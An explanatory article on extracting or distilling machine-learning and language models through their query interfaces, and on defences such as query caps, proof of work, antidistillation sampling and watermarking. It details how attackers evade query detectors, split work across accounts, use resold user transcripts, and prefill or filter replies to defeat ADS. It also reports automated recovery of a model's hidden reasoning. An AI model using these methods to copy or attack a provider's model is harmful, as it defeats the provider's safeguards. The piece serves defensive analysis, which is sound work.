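The assumption concerns a problem called learning parity with noise. A secret list of bits, such as 1, 0, 1, 1, determines an answer for every list of the same length. The answer is 0 if the number of positions where both lists have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For example, 1, 1, 0, 1 shares two such positions with the secret, so its answer is 0. A small share of the answers are then flipped at random. When the secret is long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell these answers from coin tosses without it, but someone who has the secret can predict most of them.

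An attacker can use this to hide the relations between queries. If the assumption holds, provably no efficient test the provider could run on the queries can tell them from random ones, so a better detector of the same kind doesn't help. The attacker knows the secret, so it can use the hidden relations to reconstruct the model. Karchmer and Ran Canetti developed this technique, which they call covert learning, in 2021.

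The theorem covers only models equivalent to small decision trees, and it proves that an evasive attack exists but doesn't show that the attack is practical. It also applies only to defences that judge customers by their queries. Covert queries still count towards a limit, and the provider can still check identities or change its replies. Karchmer's result therefore doesn't rule out a fixed budget per attacker, but a provider who can't enforce one has no guarantee that detection will work instead.

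Attackers of language models may not need cryptography. SeqKD attacks evaded the benchmark's detectors because they used ordinary messages, which are also useful for training the copy.

### Making each query cost more

A provider can also require the customer's computer to do a small computation before it releases each reply. In a typical scheme, the computer must find a number that, when combined with the request and passed through a hash function, gives a result starting with $n$ zero bits. Finding it by trial and error takes $2^n$ attempts on average, so each additional zero bit doubles the work. The provider needs only one calculation to check the answer.

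In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) adjusted the difficulty of the proof of work to how much information each query reveals about the model, which they estimated with tools from differential privacy. They reported that this could increase an attacker's computing effort up to 100-fold, while at most doubling honest users' effort. Accuracy doesn't suffer because the model's replies don't change.

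The scheme works only if attackers' queries reveal more about the model than honest users' queries do. An attacker who sends natural inputs, or relays real customers' questions, faces the same puzzles as everyone else. If the difficulty depends on an account's history, the attacker can also split the queries among accounts so that each one gets easy puzzles.

For large language models, a uniform work requirement would need to be very high to matter. If every reply required ten seconds of work on one processor core, sixteen million replies would take about 44,000 core-hours, which would cost $2,200 at five cents an hour. Honest customers would wait ten extra seconds for every reply, and those with old phones might wait much longer.

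A provider that charges per token makes attackers pay in proportion to what they take, but with a monthly subscription each extra reply is free up to the limit. The US agencies say that the Chinese firms cut their costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Charging heavy subscribers by use would remove that saving, but it would also raise prices for honest heavy users. It would not affect an attacker who uses stolen credentials, because someone else pays.

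### Replies that teach a copy less

Other defences try to make each reply less useful for training instead of limiting the number of queries. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes three that alter the text of the reply. A provider can also make its replies less useful by leaving information out, and OpenAI works to keep reasoning hidden for this reason.

Antidistillation sampling, or ADS, changes how the model chooses its next token. The provider uses a stand-in student model to estimate how much training on each possible token would harm a copy. If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $\Delta(t)$ is the estimated harm, the new probability is proportional to

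$$p(t)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(t)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the temperature is 1, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0.5 for the second token and zero for the others. The new probabilities are 0.39, 0.57 and 0.04. The model now prefers its original second choice, which was almost as good, while the poor third choice remains unlikely.

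DOGe gets a similar effect by retraining the model's last layer so that its output is harder to learn from. Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite the whole reply before the customer sees it.

Liu and colleagues tested these defences against three attacks of 1,000 queries each on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how much each defence changed the copy's capability, in percentage points, and its fidelity, measured by rescaled BERTScore.

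| Attack | Copy without defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD, capability | 57.62% | −0.83 | −1.07 | −0.34 |
| SeqKD, fidelity | −0.019 | −0.025 | −0.023 | −0.005 |
| QEDKS, capability | 63.34% | −3.51 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| QEDKS, fidelity | 0.142 | −0.216 | +0.038 | −0.052 |
| SODA, capability | 57.68% | +0.58 | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| SODA, fidelity | 0.043 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.006 |

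The only clear success was ADS against QEDKS. DOGe made the QEDKS copy slightly better, and no defence changed the SeqKD or SODA copy by much more than a point. Most of these changes are smaller than the gap between the benchmark's two SeqKD copies of its Llama target, so they may be due to chance. The SeqKD and SODA copies also had almost no fidelity even without a defence, so this is a weak test of whether the defences would protect against a better attack.

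The effect on honest customers is harder to judge, because the benchmark measures how well the copies perform but not how useful the altered replies are to readers. With ADS, customers more often receive the model's second choice, and a stronger setting makes both the answers and the copies worse. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that won't make its service worse for legitimate customers, and Google says it has real-time defences that can degrade student models, but neither has published measurements.

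The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering replies only when the provider suspects distillation. This protects most customers, but it depends on the detector's accuracy. At the false-alarm rate above, if one batch in a hundred came from an attacker, about five honest batches would receive degraded replies for every attacking one. Honest customers might never learn why their answers got worse. An attacker is probably more likely to notice, because the agencies say the Chinese firms run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Anthropic describes one laboratory that tried different methods in over 12,000 requests, found a few that worked and then used them in a larger campaign.

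According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers recovered a model's earlier hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The reduction is large, though this was OpenAI's internal test of its own product. The test measures how well the safeguards hide the reasoning, not how much a copy could learn from the visible replies.

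### Replies collected from honest users

An attacker can train on replies that other people requested. Anthropic says that some laboratories bought transcripts from resellers, which often save customers' conversations without telling them, and that others sent their own users' requests to Claude and kept the replies. It also says that Moonshot showed some of these replies to its users as if its own Kimi model had written them.

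A per-account limit counts each of these replies against the account that requested it, not against the laboratory that later buys the transcript and may never have had an account. If a million people each send 20 questions and a reseller saves the conversations, nobody exceeds a limit of 100, yet the buyer gets 20 million replies. Pooling accounts under one limit helps when the traffic passes through a reseller that the provider can identify, but not when the users are genuine and unconnected, like the people who posted online the ChatGPT conversations that Gudibande and colleagues used to train their copies.

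Query detectors have little to find, because real people wrote the questions for their own purposes. Identity checks would confirm that the customers are genuine. Although the buyer can't choose the queries, which can greatly reduce the number needed, they can still select the most useful examples from a large collection. Researchers should count these replies when they report an attack's queries, since training a copy on 20 million of the target's replies isn't a zero-query attack.

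Chinese laboratories compromised users' privacy by passing their conversations to Claude. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people in those conversations. Some came from services popular in the United States and Europe that route requests to different models.

A provider could try to mark its replies in a way that carries over to models trained on them. One method in the benchmark, called Radioactivity, uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to choose a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, then adds 2 to the logits of those tokens. This would raise their combined probability from 25% to 71%, for example. A copy trained on enough of this text should learn the same preference, and the provider can use the key to test for it, no matter who sent the queries.

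In the benchmark, this didn't work reliably with 1,000 replies. A statistical test for the mark gives a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing such a strong preference in a model that never learned it. For SeqKD, the p-value was 0.355 for a copy trained on unmarked replies and 0.324 for one trained on marked replies, so the test couldn't distinguish them. For QEDKS, both values were about 0.00000003, so a provider relying on the test would have falsely accused the builder of the copy trained on unmarked replies.

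## How can a query budget be turned into a bound on risk?

Even if a provider could hold each attacker to $q$ queries, a number of queries isn't a measure of harm. To connect the two, the provider needs a conditional claim. If no attacker can build a copy with fidelity above $t$ within $q$ queries, and a particular harm requires a copy with fidelity above $t$, then a cap of $q$ queries prevents that harm. With $F_{\max}(q)$ as the highest fidelity any attacker can reach with $q$ queries, the claim is

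$$F_{\max}(q) \le t \;\text{ and the harm requires fidelity} > t \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{a cap of } q \text{ prevents the harm}$$

A bound on risk from "any attacker" has to state the attacker's data, computing power and access level, because someone who already has the target's weights needs no queries.

Training a copy also involves luck, so a realistic claim allows for a small chance that each attacker passes $t$. If that chance is 1% and 100 attackers try independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If a successful attacker publishes the copy, the others can use it too.

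### Proofs and attack curves

A proved lower bound covers every method an attacker could use, including ones not yet invented, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. For the fraud filter with 1,024 equally likely cutoffs, five label queries give any attacker at most about a 3% chance of finding the exact cutoff. A leaked document that narrows the range to 128 cutoffs raises that limit to 25%. The bound applies only to exact recovery, so it does not limit harms that require only a close copy. Five well-chosen queries are enough for a copy that agrees with the filter on at least 98.4% of transactions.

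Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, prove a bound with a similar limitation for services that add normally distributed noise to their scores, with variance $\sigma^2$ for every logit. An attacker can send the same input $M$ times and average the replies, which cuts the variance of the error to $\sigma^2/M$. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the replies does better in the worst case. Removing 99% of the noise variance therefore takes 100 queries per input, so a cap of 1,000 queries gives the attacker nearly clean logits for only ten inputs. If the service derives the noise from the input, a repeated query gets an identical reply, so averaging doesn't help and the attacker has to find near-duplicate inputs instead.

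But an attacker can copy a model without clean logits for any particular input, because a surrogate trained on 1,000 different inputs with noisy scores can average out some of the noise across them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a lower bound on the number of queries needed for extraction "remains open".

Without such a bound, providers have to rely on experiments. An attack's fidelity curve shows what one method can reach, and the best possible attacker does at least as well:

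$$F_{\text{attack}}(q) \le F_{\max}(q)$$

The curve can therefore prove that a cap is too high, but not that it is low enough. The failure of known attacks within a cap is still useful evidence that it is low enough. Cryptographers trust many ciphers largely because decades of attempts to break them have failed. But extraction research has a much shorter record, and later attempts have often succeeded where earlier ones failed.

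### A cap that seemed to hold

Suppose the provider of the CIFAR-10 classifier that Jagielski and colleagues attacked believes that an attacker needs 80% fidelity to cause harm. The provider tests plain supervised training, which reaches 74% fidelity with 1,000 queries and 87% with 4,000, and so caps queries at 1,000. That cap is too high, because an attacker who uses MixMatch reaches 89% with 250 queries. The provider could have tested MixMatch, which already existed as a way of training with few labels.

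The table adds results from a different CIFAR-10 target, which Zhao and colleagues copied with and without training the surrogate on unlabelled images first.

| Target and attack | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski's target, plain training | 1,000 | 73.96% |
| Jagielski's target, MixMatch | 250 | 88.79% |
| Jagielski's target, MixMatch | 1,000 | 91.39% |
| Zhao's target, no pre-training | 1,000 | 35.38% |
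| Zhao's target, SimCLR pre-training | 1,000 | 63.60% |
| Zhao's target, MoCo pre-training | 1,000 | 71.75% |

If Zhao's target had been capped at 1,000 queries, a provider that tested only the simplest attack would have concluded that the cap limited copies to 35%. Pre-training doubled that figure with the same number of queries.

Lowering the cap might not protect the provider in the first example. Jagielski and colleagues didn't test budgets below 250 queries, so their results don't show where MixMatch drops below 80%. An attacker could also pass 80% with no queries by training well on the public CIFAR-10 labels.

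### Setting a cap

A provider should choose $t$ based on the harm it wants to prevent. If it is concerned about a rival product, $t$ is the highest accuracy it can tolerate in a copy, minus the target's own error rate. If it is concerned about adversarial examples, it can measure how often altered inputs made with copies of different quality fool the target. In Zhao's experiments with small alterations, copies with at least 70% fidelity fooled the target much more often than those with 45% or less, so a provider that could tolerate only the weaker copies' success rate might set $t$ at 45%. With larger alterations, the least faithful copy did almost as well as the best, so a provider concerned about those probably can't find a useful threshold.

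The evaluation distribution also has to match the inputs involved in the harm. If $t$ is 80%, the copies of the clothing classifier would pass the threshold on ordinary pictures but fall well short on adversarial examples.

The next step is to compare the zero-query baseline with $t$. If the baseline already exceeds $t$, no cap can prevent the harm. The baseline should include labels that the attacker could buy, which can be cheap. Zhao and colleagues report that Scale, a data-labelling company, charges six dollars to annotate an image, so 250 human labels would cost $1,500 and 4,000 would cost $24,000. Querying the target is far cheaper, but a strict cap would stop only attackers who couldn't or wouldn't pay for labels.

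The provider then has to run the strongest attacks it can, under several assumptions about the attacker's data. Zhao and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the target's training data, those who know the task and collect similar data, and those who have only unrelated data. Attackers can sometimes get a good result without related data. Zhao and colleagues' copy of a classifier trained on STL-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, reached 82% fidelity with 4,000 queries, although the attacker's images were mostly of other things.

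The benchmark by Liu and colleagues is a reasonable model for this step. Within each comparison, they keep the target, the starting surrogate and the test prompts the same, but let each attack choose its queries and train in its own way. They also test attackers who respond to a defence, for example by paraphrasing the replies or translating them into French and back before training. Unlike them, a provider should tune the training settings at every budget. Otherwise a badly trained copy, like the repetitive one that SeqKD produced from 10,000 replies, could make a large budget look safe.

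### How the assumed attacker changes the result

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by the number of queries, the number of different prompts and the interface. The interface covers what the service accepts, how it processes the model's output and what it returns. The paper sets no limit on what attackers do on their own computers, because the provider can't restrict it.

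They used this framework to retest antidistillation sampling, or ADS, the defence that favours tokens expected to harm a copy. The original test gave the attacker 5,231 school mathematics problems and one query for each. In that test, ADS cut the copy's accuracy by about 40% while costing the target about 20% of its own. Libon and colleagues changed the assumptions one at a time:

- Deleting repetitive passages from the replies before training recovered much of the copy's lost accuracy, without any extra queries.
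- Doubling the budget to 10,462 queries, and asking again when an answer was wrong, almost removed the effect of ADS at the three weakest of five settings.
- Making every reply begin with the word "First", which some services allow, added about five points. With larger budgets, the copy then recovered almost completely at all five settings.

Asking again helps the attacker only if they can recognise a wrong answer, which is easy for school mathematics with known solutions and much harder for essays. Still, a provider that relied on the original test and let customers choose how replies begin would have had very little protection.

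Honest customers also ask again when an answer is wrong, so Libon and colleagues set the attacker's minimum budget at the number of queries an honest customer would need. If a defence leaves the model right on 70% of attempts, and every attempt has the same chance of success, a customer needs on average $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ attempts per problem, or about 7,470 queries for all 5,231 problems. A test that gives the attacker fewer queries than this is unrealistic.

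This creates a constraint on the cap. If honest customers need $q_{\text{honest}}$ queries and the strongest attack passes $t$ after $q_t$, a workable cap $q$ has to satisfy

$$q_{\text{honest}} \le q < q_t$$

If attackers need fewer queries than honest customers do, no query cap can stop extraction without also restricting those customers. The provider then has to reduce the information in each reply or accept the risk.

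### Margins and repeated tests

The cap also needs a margin below $q_t$. Part of the margin covers measurement error and variation between training runs, which a provider can estimate by repeating the attack. The larger part covers better attacks that don't exist yet. On CIFAR-10, moving from plain training to MixMatch cut the queries needed at least 16-fold. If the strongest known attack passes $t$ at 16,000 queries, dividing by 16 gives a cap of 1,000. Future improvements may be larger, so this cap is a judgement about risk and not a guarantee.

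A provider can lower the cap when a better attack appears, but it can't take back the replies it has already sent. An attacker who saved 10,000 replies can train a new copy on them with the new method. The provider therefore has to set the cap low enough to protect against attacks developed after the queries, for as long as a copy would be harmful.

Libon and colleagues recommend repeating the test whenever the interface changes. Since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, for example, Anthropic no longer lets customers choose how replies begin, and many providers have restricted access to token probabilities. An old test can overestimate the risk after restrictions like these, or underestimate it after a new feature is added.

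### How published frameworks choose their numbers

Existing frameworks give more guidance on choosing a query budget than on deciding how much copying counts as harmful. Libon and colleagues suggest basing the budget on what an attacker could afford compared with the next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch. They also recommend testing several budgets and interfaces, but they don't propose a threshold for harmful copying.

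Wang and colleagues let the provider choose what share of its normal accuracy a suspicious account should get, then calculate how much noise to add to the replies. They tested targets of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The provider can control the quality of its replies precisely, but choosing 80% over 70% still requires some idea of how good a copy has to be to cause harm.

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* starts instead from a budget of 500 queries and measures the resulting fidelity, describing the two as "inseparable". Reporting the two together is good practice, but the measured fidelity is evidence about risk only when compared with a threshold. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) mentions ML-Doctor, a framework for assessing how vulnerable a model is to extraction, which could be used for the testing step.

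A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, would have to include the threshold, the budget and evidence that the provider can enforce it.

### What voids the bound

Even a well-chosen cap stops working when an assumption behind it fails.

- An attacker with pooled accounts can make more than $q$ queries.
- Richer replies make each query more valuable. A cap of 10 million queries, for example, would have stopped the label-only attack on a network with about 100,000 weights, but not the attacks that used precise outputs on networks of that size.
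- Attackers can use replies that other people requested. Oksuz and colleagues describe the same problem with explanations, which an attacker may obtain after a customer shares them or someone steals them. Limits on the attacker's own queries don't cover these.
- Leaked weights give an attacker a perfect copy without any queries.
- Side channels reveal information through the hardware. Jagielski and colleagues describe an attack by Batina and others that recovered a digit classifier's weights, with an average error of 0.0025, by monitoring a microprocessor as it ran the model. Their own worst-case bound on queries assumes that attackers see only inputs and outputs, and they note that exact copying becomes practical without that assumption.
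- A related open model gives the attacker a head start. Many developers build on public models, and some release smaller versions of their own. An attacker who starts from one of these may have a zero-query baseline close to $t$.

Some of these changes, such as another company releasing a similar model, happen without any action by the provider. The provider therefore has to keep measuring the baseline after setting the cap.

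### Limits that renew

Many services limit queries per day or per month and then reset the count. A limit of $b$ queries a day allows $bT$ queries in $T$ days, so it bounds the attacker's speed but not the total. The protection this gives depends on how many queries the attack needs. At 100 queries a day, an attacker would have the 250 queries for the MixMatch attack on the third day. Recovering a one-hidden-layer network with 100,000 weights from precise logits takes about 1.2 million queries, which would take about 33 years at the same rate.

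To cap total queries, the provider has to set a rate limit equal to the total allowed divided by the time the target model stays in service. A cap of 1,000 queries over one year allows fewer than three a day, which might be enough for a lender's customers but would be far too few for a chatbot.

Replacing the target might seem to reset the count, but the attacker keeps the old copy and the old replies. If the copy agrees with the old target on a share $F$ of inputs, and the old and new targets agree on a share $G$, then

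$$\text{fidelity to the new target} \ge F + G - 1$$

Suppose the old target is 95% accurate and its replacement 97%. They can disagree on at most 8% of inputs, so their agreement $G$ is at least 92%. A copy with 94% fidelity to the old target then has at least 86% fidelity to the new one before the attacker queries it. Two accurate models can't differ much on the same inputs, so upgrading the target doesn't restore the query budget.

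Replacing the model does more to prevent weight recovery. If the provider trains the new network from fresh random weights, partial results from attacking the old one are probably useless. If it only adjusts the old weights, the attacker may still be able to reuse much of the earlier work. A thief who wants a working product can keep selling the old copy, although customers may prefer the newer model.

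### Harms that take one query

Some harms need only one successful query, such as a fraudulent payment that gets past a filter or a chatbot reply that explains how to make a weapon. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $q$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^q$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, an attacker with 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of succeeding. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a cap of ten queries, which few customers would accept. The provider has to lower $p$ instead, by making the model refuse more reliably or by checking its replies.

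A query budget works better against extraction because the attacker has to accumulate replies, and a single label reveals little. The provider can therefore allow ordinary use and still stop an attacker partway. This advantage is smaller when the early queries help the copy most, as they did on CIFAR-10. It is smaller still for language models, since one reply can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning.

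The two kinds of harm can also be stages of one attack. *Securing AI Systems* describes extraction as a step toward other attacks, including evasion with adversarial examples. An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a copy has to send it to the target only once. A query budget can make the copy harder to build, but it can't stop that last query, so the provider still needs a target that resists adversarial examples.
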